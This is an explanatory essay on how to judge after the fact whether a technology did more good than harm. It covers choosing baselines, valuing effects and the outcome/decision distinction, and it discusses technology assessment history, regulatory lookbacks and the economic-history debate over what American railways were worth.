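# How to judge, after the fact, whether a transformative technology did more good than harm

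## What it means to say a technology was worth having

Evaluating a technology retrospectively means trying to work out whether it left people better off than they would have been without it, once they have lived with it long enough to see its effects. Economists, historians and public health researchers all do this, with different tools. They judge *ex post* (afterwards), using a record of what happened, whereas an *ex ante* judgement (made beforehand) rests on forecasts. In the University of Queensland's *Context matters*, a teaching text on cost-benefit analysis, the ex ante question is whether a project will be worthwhile, and the ex post question is whether it was a good one.

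Governments already judge, after the fact, whether roads, schools and water plants were worth building. In New South Wales, official policy recommends an ex post cost-benefit analysis for any initiative that costs more than $50 million, and NSW Treasury's *Ex-post Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2023) lays out the steps. Much of the method also works for technologies, but it is harder to apply. A road has a budget, an opening date and a location, whereas nuclear power and social media were not adopted through any single decision, their effects cross borders, and the rest of society has adapted to them.

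The historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg's much-quoted law states that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) explained that a technology has consequences far beyond its immediate purpose, and that the same device can turn out well in one setting and badly in another. He thought historians had a duty to compare "the what-might-have-been against what actually happened", which is difficult mostly because it is hard to establish what might have been.

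### Four cases

Nuclear power stations split uranium atoms and use the heat to drive turbines. The first ones fed public grids in the mid-1950s, and construction boomed in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Global highlights for 2025*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, their share of the world's electricity peaked at around 17% in the mid-1990s and was 9% in 2025, although total output reached a record that year. Critics point to the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), to waste that stays dangerous for millennia, and to the overlap with nuclear weapons.

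Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that chemists working for General Motors developed around 1930 to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia. They do not burn and are barely toxic, and after the Second World War manufacturers also put them into air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production.

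Leaded fuel is petrol with a lead compound added to stop it igniting too early in the cylinder. This let car makers build engines with higher compression and therefore more power. It went on sale in the United States in 1923 and was the usual fuel in most of the world for half a century. Exhaust fumes spread the lead through air, dust and soil, and lead damages the nervous system, especially in young children. Rich countries began to withdraw leaded fuel in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

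Social media services let people post material for one another, and the companies that run them sell advertising. Facebook opened in 2004, and smartphones helped such services reach billions of users during the 2010s. Most users pay nothing, so the benefit is hard to measure. The alleged harms include damage to teenagers' mental health and to political life, but researchers still disagree about how large these harms are and how much of them social media causes.

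### Outcomes and decisions

Someone who asks whether leaded petrol was worth having may want to know how things turned out, or whether the people who adopted it chose well given what they could have known. These two questions can have different answers.

Decision analysts treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. One of them, Ward Edwards, called a decision a bet, whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome" (quoted in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988). The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a good poker player, who makes the play with the best chance of winning even when that chance is only 51%, and so loses almost half the time while playing correctly. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome*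 (2022) gives the example of a driver who sets off dead drunk and gets home without an accident.

Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, the bus crashes in a freak accident, and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians judge an act by its actual consequences and accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others judge it by the consequences a person could reasonably have foreseen. Alice did nothing wrong by that standard, but Bob did when he fed his children a hamburger without noticing that it was rotten.

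The engineers who put CFCs into refrigerators in the 1930s resemble Alice. They were replacing gases that sometimes killed people in their kitchens, and nobody yet had a theory linking such a stable gas to the ozone layer. Leaded petrol looks more like Bob's hamburger. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and in the 1920s some of them warned publicly about the exhaust. An analyst could conclude that both technologies did more harm than good, but that only the decision to use leaded petrol was a bad one.

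Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes in judging decisions. When we do not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the danger was visible at the time. A result can also help us estimate the odds for the next choice of the same kind. Using outcomes in any other way is outcome bias, which means rating a decision higher or lower because of luck. The second use requires a run of similar cases, which we have for nuclear reactors, with hundreds to learn from, but not for CFCs, which the world adopted only once.

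### The technology, a use of it, or a rule about it

People also confuse judging a technology with judging one use of it or a law that restricts it. The insecticide DDT shows why the difference matters. Western countries banned it after scientists found that it threatened birds and fish, and they could afford to because substitutes that did the same job were only slightly more expensive. India went on using it, mainly against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures showing that Indian malaria cases fell from 100 million a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. Those figures only compare India before and after, so part of the drop may have had other causes. But even a much smaller effect would be reason to judge spraying against malaria in India separately from spraying crops in a country with no malaria and plenty of alternatives.

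Judging a regulation requires a separate comparison. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that both the US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis and a revision proposed twenty years later encourage agencies to forecast the world without the regulation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, applies the same reasoning to judgements after the event, arguing that nobody can know what a rule did without comparing what followed with what would probably have happened without it.

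To judge the Montreal Protocol, we can compare what happened with a world in which CFC production continued after 1987. That world may have been much worse, and the treaty a great success, but that doesn't tell us whether the refrigerators of 1950 were worth having. The case against one use of CFCs also doesn't carry over to the others. Hairspray makers had cheap alternatives, while makers of asthma inhalers needed years longer to find a safe replacement.

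### The verdict as a sum

Once it is clear what is on trial, the judgement takes the form of a subtraction, repeated for every person and every year and then added up:

Net benefit = Σ over people and years of (value in the actual world − value in the baseline world)

The baseline, or counterfactual, is the world without the technology or with it used differently. Whoever applies the formula must supply four inputs: the baseline, the effects, the values placed on those effects, and the date to stop adding them up.

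NSW Treasury's example of a drinking water treatment plant can illustrate all four. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the plant costs $200,000 and hospital admissions for waterborne disease fall from 100 a year to 40. If better housing would have cut admissions to 70 anyway, the plant prevented 30 a year, not 60. At $2,000 an admission, that is worth $60,000 a year. From the same admissions data, an analyst who counts three years of benefits finds a loss of $20,000, while one who counts four finds a gain of $40,000. If each admission is valued at $5,000 to include the patient's suffering as well as the hospital's bill, the plant pays for itself by the end of the second year.

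The baseline is usually the hardest of the four to defend, because nobody can observe it. NSW Treasury defines it as the most likely scenario without the initiative, which need not mean doing nothing. If the government rebuilds a school that is falling down, the right comparison may be keeping the old school open with heavy repairs. Similarly, the baseline for a technology is whatever people would have used instead. Without CFCs, people would still have had refrigerators. These might have run on ammonia, or on some other chemical that a rival firm would have found a few years later, and CFCs would be judged differently against each. The Mercatus Center recommends that analysts who are unsure of the baseline compare the options against several.

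Changing only the end date of an assessment can reverse its verdict. Kranzberg describes how people once welcomed industrial smoke as a sign of prosperity and later recognised it as pollution. Builders then raised chimneys by hundreds of feet to spare the neighbours, and a few years later the sulphur dioxide was falling as acid rain on distant lakes and forests. Anyone who had studied only the neighbours early on would have judged the tall chimneys a success.

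"DDT did more good than harm" has to be made more specific before it counts as a verdict. One verdict that evidence could show to be wrong is "Spraying DDT against malaria did more good than harm for people in India up to 1970, compared with the other insecticides India could then afford."

### Finding the effects and valuing them

Some effects of a technology are easy to miss. Joseph Coates, who gave technology assessment its first formal definition in 1976, wanted it to emphasise consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". IAIA's *Technology Assessment* retells his example, in which people who stayed in to watch television went to fewer clubs and saw less of their neighbours, grew isolated, relied too heavily on their spouses for company, and divorced more often. Each step is plausible, but the example does not show how many divorces television caused, because divorce laws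 and women's employment were changing in the same decades.

One way to find out is a natural experiment, an event or rule that exposes some people and not similar others, so that researchers can compare the two groups. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021) gives the example of American school-leaving laws. Pupils born early in the year reach the leaving age sooner than classmates born late in the year, so on average they get slightly less schooling, for reasons unrelated to talent or ambition. They also earn less as adults, which is good evidence that schooling raises pay. One limit that matters for technologies is that the estimate holds only for the people whose behaviour the rule changed, here those who left school when the law let them.

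When the harm comes from a substance, researchers often rely on a dose-response relation, a rule that links the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes two basic shapes: a threshold, below which doses do no harm, and a straight line down to zero, where even the smallest dose carries some risk. Suppose that 100 units of a pollutant give one person in 1,000 cancer, and that ten million people each receive one unit. Their combined exposure would cause 100 cancers if the straight line is right, but none if there is a threshold at 10 units. Data on doses that low are often missing, so researchers choose between the shapes partly by reasoning about how the substance acts in the body.

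Estimates of what a technology's effects are worth to people start from what they would pay for them. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for something, minus what they did pay. *Sold Fast* (Kaiman, 2025) gives the example of a shop that sells boxes of chocolates at $20 each to three customers who would have paid up to $60, $45 and $30. Their surplus is $40, $25 and $10, or $75 in all, which is more than the $60 the shop took. Sales figures can therefore badly understate a benefit, and for a free service they provide almost no information about it.

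A technology can also affect people who neither buy nor sell it. Harms and benefits that fall on people who did not choose them are called externalities. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives examples of both: a homeowner who lives near a smokestack is harmed, while a firm's research adds to knowledge that others then use. An assessment of a technology should count both kinds. Leaded petrol could give every driver a surplus and still do more harm than good once its effects on children living beside the road are included.

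Analysts can measure the value of something by asking what people would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up, and NSW Treasury notes that the second question generally produces larger figures. Some effects can't be priced. Anderson (2025) recalls in *Choosing Our Technological Futures* that benefit-cost analysis left these effects out, while technology assessment included social, political and ethical factors and gave up on a precise total. NSW Treasury now tells analysts to describe unpriced effects in words, with evidence, beside the figures.

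Adding up benefits and harms is contestable. It requires a price for a life saved (the value of a statistical life) and a rate for weighing later years against earlier ones (the discount rate). A positive total can also hide heavy losses for some people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers give extra weight to the worst off, while others refuse to add and instead rank whole worlds.

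### Risks that did not come true

The four inputs leave out risks that never led to harm, which many people care about a great deal. Imagine a dam that had a one in ten chance of bursting during its working life and drowning a thousand people, but never burst. Under the formula as written, it counts as zero deaths, the same as a dam that could not have failed. Yet the people downstream faced an expected loss of a hundred lives, and most of us would hesitate to say that the dam did them no harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely raises the same problem.

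A fifth question is how the account should treat dangers that people faced but escaped. An analyst can enter zero, reasoning that a verdict on outcomes should count only what happened. Or the analyst can enter the expected loss, which is the chance of the damage multiplied by its size, and must then choose between the odds as people saw them at the time and the odds that later evidence suggests. The choice hardly matters for hairspray or chocolates, but it matters a great deal for nuclear technology, which, as Kranzberg wrote in the last years of the Cold War, offered unlimited energy and also "the possibility of worldwide destruction".

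## How retrospective assessments came to be done, and how well forecasts held up

People first began studying past technologies regularly in order to predict the effects of new ones. By the late 1960s many Americans were uneasy about pollution, nuclear policy and the war in Indochina, and politicians wanted to know about a technology's side effects before the public had to live with them. In 1969 a House subcommittee held hearings on Congressman Emilio Daddario's proposal for a board that would give Congress "early warning". Scientific American's *The Assessment of Technology* reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel also recommended new federal machinery to provide such warning. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and Daddario became its director. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the agency's job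 was to give early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, and it produced about 750 publications in a little over two decades.

Joseph Coates ran a parallel programme at the National Science Foundation, and his emphasis on unintended, indirect and delayed effects became standard. His 1976 definition of technology assessment covers policy studies of how introducing, extending or modifying a technology may affect society. Coates's emphasis suits a body that advises legislators, because manufacturers already know and advertise what their products are for, but nobody is paid to look for effects that appear late or fall on third parties.

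Between 1971 and 1977 the foundation paid for 43 assessments and 23 related studies, many of them about method. *Frameworks and Factors Affecting Integration Within Technology Assessments* (Rossini, Porter and colleagues, 1978), for instance, studied how assessment teams combine their separate pieces of work. Porter later recalled, in the journal of the International Association for Impact Assessment, that believers in free enterprise called technology assessment "technology arrestment".

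### Testing the method on old technologies

Nobody can check an assessment of a new technology until decades later. The foundation therefore also paid for retrospective technology assessments, which apply the same questions to a technology whose effects are already known, such as the telegraph. The analyst goes back to a date before most people had adopted the technology, reconstructs what informed people then knew and expected, and compares that with what followed. A method that does badly on this test deserves little trust when applied to newer technologies.

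The historian Joel Tarr edited a volume of retrospective assessments in 1977. IAIA cites him as concluding that it is nearly impossible to predict the full effects of a technological change or how they will combine with other social and economic forces. IAIA adds that assessors never meant to predict exact effects and dates, only to spot trends and risks early. On that view, it is fair to judge assessors by whether they would have been examining the trends and risks that turned out to matter.

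Vary Coates, a policy analyst, and Bernard Finn, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, studied the Atlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The cable is a convenient test case because the change it brought has a clear date. An earlier cable had failed within weeks in 1858, and until 1866 news still crossed the ocean at the speed of a ship. Most of the technologies people argue about today started more gradually.

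The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool took on a harder case, the telephone. He gathered what people had said between 1876 and the Second World War about its social effects, and used the hindsight of 1976 to ask which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) write that most of these forecasts dealt with when telephones would be available, what people would use them for, the side effects of that use, how telephones would interact with other technologies, and whether they would help society meet its goals. While Pool was assessing forecasts, economic historians were already trying to put a money value on the railways by calculating their social savings.

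Some forecasts about the telephone were very good. In an 1878 letter to the organisers of a new telephone company, Alexander Graham Bell proposed running wires from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. Customers at the time mostly used telephones in pairs joined by a private wire. The forecasts that telephones would defeat crime look much worse. They came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement.

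Pool concluded that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Technical analysis shows what engineers could build, and market analysis shows who would pay for it and how much. Most of the forecasts contained little market analysis.

That lesson is plausible, but the telephone is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Bell was advising the people who were going to build the system, so his forecast may have come true partly because they acted on it. Book and Frontani make a similar point about the internet, saying that published predictions gave inventors an agenda. The crime forecasts are harder to test. We can check a forecast of how many telephones there would be by counting them, but to test a forecast that telephones would reduce crime, we have to estimate how much crime there would have been without them. If crime rose for other reasons but telephones slowed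 the rise a little, the reformers were partly right.

Book and Frontani repeated Pool's exercise with 244 predictions about the internet made from 1993 to 1995. They chose predictions from *Wired*, the *New York Times* and other prominent publications because they reasoned that visible predictions have the most influence. That sample is reasonable for studying influence, but it's a poor test of how well the best-informed people could have forecast. Expertise may not have helped much, though. Book and Frontani cite a study in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed.

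It is easier to score forecasts of whether inventions would arrive at all. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. These figures don't show whether a forecaster could predict if people would be better off for having the inventions.

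### What historians objected to

Historians complained early on that technology assessors paid too little attention to the past. In his 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association, the medievalist Lynn White Jr. said that the field lacked "a sense of depth in time". He called this the Hudson Institute syndrome, after the think tank that Kahn had founded. He blamed it partly on training, since most systems analysts came from engineering or from social sciences that look mainly at the present, and their clients wanted advice about what to do next. White also doubted that counting could settle such questions, since even a decision based on numbers depends on a judgement of quality.

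The retrospective studies might have answered the first complaint, but they did not change the field's habits. In 1988 the historian Eda Kranakis tried to map how history and technology assessment were related. According to *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017), assessors still seldom used historical research, and those who did tended to use it haphazardly, often as a quick analogy.

Many historians distrust such analogies because circumstances differ from one case to the next. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* recounts how a bad analogy led to contradictory policies on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology researchers had absorbed an oversimplified story about how genetically modified crops met public opposition, and they were anxious to avoid the same opposition. Officials called for studies of the ethical and social aspects of nanotechnology, while outsiders who wanted to discuss its risks were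 treated as opponents.

The historian John Tosh is more hopeful, arguing that a careful analogy can help people see what is distinctive about their own situation. That seems the right way to use the telephone and the cable. An assessor can learn from them which kinds of effect contemporaries overlooked, though two cases can't establish that a forecasting method works in general.

### Looking back at regulations

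In 1995 a Republican Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, though technology assessment continued in European parliaments. American economists have continued a narrower kind of retrospective study, the lookback review of a regulation. Federal agencies routinely forecast the costs and benefits of major new rules, and a lookback compares the forecast with what happened over the following years. These forecasts are much easier to check than Pool's because they include dates, numbers and a stated baseline. Other scholars have tested cost-benefit analysis itself retrospectively, by asking what it would have advised about lead in petrol.

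*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) brought together nine such studies organised by the research institute Resources for the Future. Each started with one of the agency's forecasts, such as the cost of a rule or the pollution it would prevent. The researchers then collected data on what had happened, estimated what would have happened without the rule, and compared the difference with the forecast.

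Most of the researchers built their baseline from a comparison group. One study looked at a rule that required egg farmers to take precautions against a type of salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. Other types are common in poultry but not in eggs, and they respond to the same risk factors. For example, a hot summer might increase illness from all types, but the rule should reduce illness only from the egg type. So the study measured how illness from the egg type changed after the rule and subtracted the change in illness from the other types, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The study could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

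Where there was no suitable comparison group, the researchers had to find something else:

- For a programme that let power stations trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, they used a computer model to simulate 2002 without trading. Health damage came out several billion dollars lower in the simulation, because trading had moved emissions from the west to the more crowded east.
- For a rule that required biofuel in petrol and diesel, they took the market price of biofuel credits as an upper limit on its cost. At times in 2013 and 2014 that price was as much as 1,400% above the official estimate.
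- For efficiency standards on household appliances, they compared actual prices and quality directly with the government's forecasts. This gives the standards credit for every improvement the forecasters missed, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway.

The nine studies yielded 34 comparisons between a forecast and a later estimate. Morgenstern counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later estimate.

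| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Morgenstern interprets this as a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and notes that several earlier reviews found the same. However, the result for costs relies mostly on two studies. Of the ten overestimates, five come from the study of appliance standards and four from the study of a loan scheme for water treatment plants in four states. In the appliance study, the purchase price of washing machines also left out part of what the standard cost people, because front-loading models developed mould, for which a court settlement later compensated their owners.

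Morgenstern found that several agencies relied on outdated information about what firms were already doing, which would push cost and benefit forecasts in the same direction. Suppose an agency expects a rule to make 100 identical factories fit filters at $1 million each, but 40 have already done so under state law. The rule will cost $60 million instead of $100 million, and it will remove only 60% as much pollution as the agency expected. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but the ratio of benefits to costs hasn't changed, so the agency can still be right that the rule is worth having.

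The findings may not apply to other regulations, because of how the organisers chose the cases. They had planned to study whole classes of rules, so that nobody could pick the interesting ones, but the data were not good enough. Instead, they invited proposals and selected them partly for originality and scientific merit. Researchers tend to propose cases that have good data and a publishable result, and there is no reason to think such rules are typical. Morgenstern concedes the possible bias, says the sample is too small and varied for statistical inference, and recommends drawing future cases at random.

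The later estimates can also be wrong. They rest on better data than the forecasts did, but other researchers might have built a different baseline, so some of the gaps between forecast and outcome could come from errors in the later estimates.

### Why so few lookbacks add everything up

Very few of these reviews weigh total benefits against total costs, as a verdict requires. Even in Morgenstern's collection, several rules on toxic emissions have a score for effectiveness but none for cost. The study of water treatment loans found that plants discharged cleaner water after receiving a loan, but the researchers could not estimate what the cleaner water was worth.

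Part of the reason is that firms usually keep what a rule cost them confidential. Tradable permits are an exception, since their prices are public. A baseline is also hard to establish. Regulators are reluctant to protect some people from pollution and not others for the sake of an experiment, and a comparison with unregulated firms can mislead if they compete with the regulated ones. If a rule raises costs at one paper mill, an unregulated rival may sell more paper and pollute more, which makes the rule look more effective than it was.

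Most agencies have also shown little interest in retrospective studies, and money for them has been short, according to earlier researchers whom Morgenstern quotes. When agencies do review their old rules, they mostly look for paperwork to cut or respond to the loudest complaints. They need approval from the White House budget office to collect new data from firms, which slows reviews further. In 2016 a bipartisan group of former heads of the White House office that reviews regulations recommended that agencies plan how to evaluate a rule while they are still writing it. An agency that did so could arrange for a comparison group and start collecting data before the rule changed anything.

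## Choosing the world to compare with: the case of the American railways

Researchers who study a regulation can sometimes find a comparison group, but there is no second United States that developed without railways. Economists have had to describe a hypothetical one, and they have argued about it since 1960. Their estimates of what the country would have lost in 1890 without railways range from under 3% of national output to more than a quarter. They disagree mostly about how people would have lived and traded, and how to value the difference.

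### Five baselines

"Without railways" can mean several things, and the same is true of any technology. Each version of the baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Never invented | How much did the technology matter? |
| Invented later | What was it worth to have it early? |
| Replaced by the best substitute | How much better was it than what people would have built instead? |
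| Used under earlier regulation | What did slow lawmaking cost? |
| One developer fewer | What did a single inventor or firm add? |

The never-invented baseline is a world without the technology but with whatever else existed. Without railways, American farmers in 1890 would have had rivers, lakes, wagons and the canals already dug. This baseline suits a historian who wants to know how much railways mattered, although no government or investor could have chosen such a world.

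An invented-later baseline is often more realistic, because several inventors tend to work on the same problem at once. If a rival would have succeeded ten years later, the first inventor deserves credit or blame for the technology's effects during those ten years and for any lasting effects of the head start. With the best-substitute baseline, the analyst also assumes that people would have invested in an alternative. Without railways, Americans might have dug more canals, and countries without nuclear power would probably have burned more coal and gas.

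The comparison to use when judging legislators is a world with the same technology but earlier regulation, such as one where governments listened to the doctors who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. Atmospheric scientists have done the reverse for CFCs, simulating the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol.

Removing one developer usually makes less difference than removing the technology. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a survey of how economic historians value inventions, describes von Tunzelmann's study of steam power in Britain. He estimated that all the steam engines in use in 1800 were worth about 0.2% of national output, and that James Watt's improvements accounted for roughly half. Without Watt, factory and mine owners would still have had the older atmospheric engines. Both figures would be larger for a later year, since few engines were running in 1800.

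### Social savings and what they overstate

In a 1962 article, the economic historian Robert Fogel summed up the prevailing view that railways were indispensable to American growth and had driven westward farming, modern manufacturing and the rise of the corporation. Their importance seemed obvious because they had spread so fast and so far. Fogel replied that a technology can be used everywhere and still be worth little. If railways had been identical to canals but slightly cheaper, every shipper would have switched to them, and the country would hardly have been richer.

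To value an innovation, we therefore need to know how much it cut costs as well as how much people used it. Fogel multiplied the two:

Social savings = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity used after the innovation

If a million people each pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. For the railways, Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the goods that trains carried in 1890 between the same places without trains.

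The formula needs only prices and quantities, which helps when the records are a century old. But people would have shipped less at the old price. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter of the growth in Midwestern farmland during the 1850s to the arrival of railways. Without railways, farmers would not have grown much of that grain, so they would not have paid to move it by wagon.

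Consumer surplus allows for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that freight falls from $10 a ton to $2, that shippers send 100 tons at the new rate, and that demand has an elasticity of −1, so shippers spend $200 in total whatever the rate. At $10 they would have sent only 20 tons. The social saving is $8 on each of the 100 tons, or $800. But only the 20 tons that would have moved anyway save the full $8. Moving each of the other 80 tons was worth between $2 and $10 to the shipper. The total gain is the area under the demand curve between the two rates, which is $200 × ln 5, or about $322. That is 40% of the social saving.

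More generally, if the old price was *r* times the new one and the elasticity is −1, consumer surplus as a share of social savings is:

ln *r* / (*r* − 1)

The share is 95% when the price falls by 10%. Leunig calculates that the share drops to 69% when the price halves, 40% when the price falls to a fifth of its original level, and 26% when it falls to a tenth.

The gap between social savings and consumer surplus also widens when demand is more elastic, and when people used little of the product before the innovation. A small improvement to something everybody already buys barely changes how much they buy, so the two measures nearly agree. A transformative technology tends to cut prices sharply and create uses that hardly existed before, and the social savings formula values all this new use as though people would have paid the old price for it. For passenger trains in England and Wales in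 1865, Foreman-Peck estimated that travel had become at least eight times cheaper than by stagecoach, with a demand elasticity of −1.3. On those figures, social savings are 4.5 times the consumer surplus.

Fogel wanted to show that the railways were not indispensable, so he could use a formula that overstated the loss from doing without them. If even the overstated loss was small, the true loss had to be smaller still. He later agreed that economists should estimate elasticities instead of assuming that demand does not respond to price. An elasticity of −1 would have cut his estimate for farm goods by 28%.

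Economists who study computers often use growth accounting, which gives higher figures than social savings. It measures how much a technology contributed to growth, but treats the labour and capital the technology used as though they would otherwise have been idle.

### Fogel's 2.7%

Fogel found a small loss mainly because water transport was cheap. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists the rates he used: 0.49 cents to move a ton one mile by river, 0.63 cents by rail and 23.1 cents by wagon. Wagons were too expensive to compete on a long journey, but boats could compete with trains, even allowing for slower trips, lost cargo and canals that froze in winter.

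Fogel divided farm freight into two parts. For the long hauls from the Midwest to the East and South, doing without railways would have cost at most $73 million a year, or 0.6% of national output. The shorter trips from farms to Midwestern markets mattered more, because without a railway nearby, farmers would have had to take their crops by wagon to the nearest waterway. Fogel assumed that farming would have stopped on land more than 40 miles from navigable water. The loss there was the land's annual rent, $154 million, since a railway cannot be worth more to a field than the field produces. Longer wagon trips on the remaining land added $94 million. The total for long and short hauls was $321 million, or about 2.7% of output.

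When Fogel extended the calculation to other freight, he got no more than 4.7%. Albert Fishlow, another careful economic historian, got about twice that for the same year, mainly because he treated the data differently.

The result would have been much larger without the waterways. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the railways would have been worth more than a third of national income in 1890. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, are around 20% to 40%. The busiest American lines were among the least valuable, because they ran along routes that boats already served. Fishlow attributed only 8% of the social saving to the trunk lines.

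The same pattern appears outside transport. Bakker estimated that cinema in 1938 was worth 2.3% of national output in the United States but only 0.32% in Britain, where live entertainment was much cheaper. Both estimates use the same year and method, so they are easier to compare than most of the railway figures.

Fogel's result can also be expressed as a delay. In a later essay on Fogel's book, Lance Davis wrote that without railways Americans would not have reached their income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March. A three-month delay seems too short. If income per person was growing by 2% a year, it would have taken more than a year to make up a loss of 2.7%. Three months is about right for the 0.6% lost on long-distance trade alone.

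### Land values and the 3.2% estimate

Fogel's 40-mile limit was crude, and he drew it without modern mapping software. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead estimated the effect on farmland in every county. A new line in Iowa also changed what farmers in Ohio could sell and where, so comparing counties with and without railways would not have been enough. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties and used it to measure each county's market access, which is high when a county can trade cheaply with many people.

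They then looked at how land values rose as market access improved between 1870 and 1890. Workers and capital can move to a well-placed county until they earn no more there than elsewhere, but land cannot move. The benefit of a better location therefore ends up in the price of land.

Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that without any railways, the cheapest routes would have been much more expensive and farmland would have lost 60% of its value. According to their 2013 draft, all American farmland yielded about 5.35% of national output a year, so a 60% loss would equal 3.2% of annual output.

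This is a little higher than Fogel's figure, partly because a dense railway network also helped farms that were already fairly close to water. But the method could not have produced a figure above 5.35%, which would have been the loss if every farm in the country had become worthless. If railways mattered more than that, some of their benefits must not show up in the price of farmland.

### Factories that were too small

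In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used the manufacturing census and found that manufacturers in a county spent, on average, only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. In an efficient market, firms keep expanding until an extra dollar of inputs produces only a dollar's worth of goods. They interpret the gap as evidence that many firms were too small, perhaps because the firms could not borrow or limited output to keep prices high. Economists call such obstacles distortions.

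Railways gave these firms more customers and cheaper materials, and the firms grew. Each extra dollar they spent produced more than a dollar's worth of goods, so this growth was a gain even though the firms did not become noticeably more efficient. Fogel's method and the land-value method both leave this gain out because they assume that an extra dollar of spending produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods.

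The size of the gain depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railways. If the population had been the same, more people would have crowded into counties near water, and national productivity (the value of everything produced minus the cost of the inputs) would have been 5.5% lower. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add this loss to Fogel's 2.7%, which covers only the extra cost of transport, for a total of about 8%.

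If fewer immigrants had come, there would also have been fewer workers and less production overall. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated the loss for several population sizes, along with the change in workers' welfare, which they measure by real wages:

| Population without railways | Loss of productivity | Loss of workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
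| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |

The last row gives the 27% that people usually quote. Most of it comes from multiplying three numbers. The gap between output and inputs averaged 13.2 cents per dollar of revenue across the economy. Inputs would have fallen by about two thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms. Total revenue was 1.6 times national output, because businesses sell many goods to one another before a consumer buys them. Multiplying 0.132 by 1.11 by 1.6 gives a logarithmic fall of 0.234, or about 21%. The rest comes from production shifting away from the counties with the largest gaps.

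The table also shows why anyone giving a verdict has to say which people it covers. Workers lose nothing in the scenario with the largest loss of productivity, because in that calculation people stay away until American wages are as high as they were with railways. The people who stay at home are no worse off for it. If everybody comes anyway, productivity falls much less, but workers lose almost a third of their real wages. An analyst who cares about the size of the American economy could rank the four scenarios in the opposite order from one who cares about the people working in it.

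Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between the extremes. The 33% row removes immigrants and their American-born children, and the 51% row has immigration responding to the railways about as strongly as migration within the country did.

The 27% also relies on a guess about farms and other businesses. Detailed data on inputs existed only for manufacturing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed that the other businesses in a county had the same gaps as its factories. If only the factories had gaps, the estimated loss falls to 16.5%. Their 99% confidence interval, from 24.67% to 26.87%, leaves out this uncertainty and reflects only sampling variation in the manufacturing data. The case for a substantial loss beyond transport costs is good, but the size of that loss is much less certain than the interval suggests.

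### Why social savings stopped being a ceiling

Fogel's ceiling depends on an argument about how people adapt. Without railways, a shipper could always pay more to keep shipping the same goods, and would stop only if stopping cost less. So the loss could never exceed the extra cost of shipping those goods without railways.

Suppose a ton of goods is worth $25 to buyers and takes $20 of labour and materials to make. Freight costs $2 by rail and $10 without it, so the social saving is $8. Shipped by rail, the ton yields a surplus of $3. Without rail it would lose $5, so the maker would stop producing it, and the country would lose only the $3 surplus, well under the $8 ceiling.

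Now suppose buyers value the ton at $40, but the maker can borrow only enough to spend $25 on it. By rail the total cost is $22, so production goes ahead and yields a surplus of $18. Without rail the cost is $30. Production would still be worthwhile, but the maker cannot afford it and stops. The country loses $18, more than twice the social saving.

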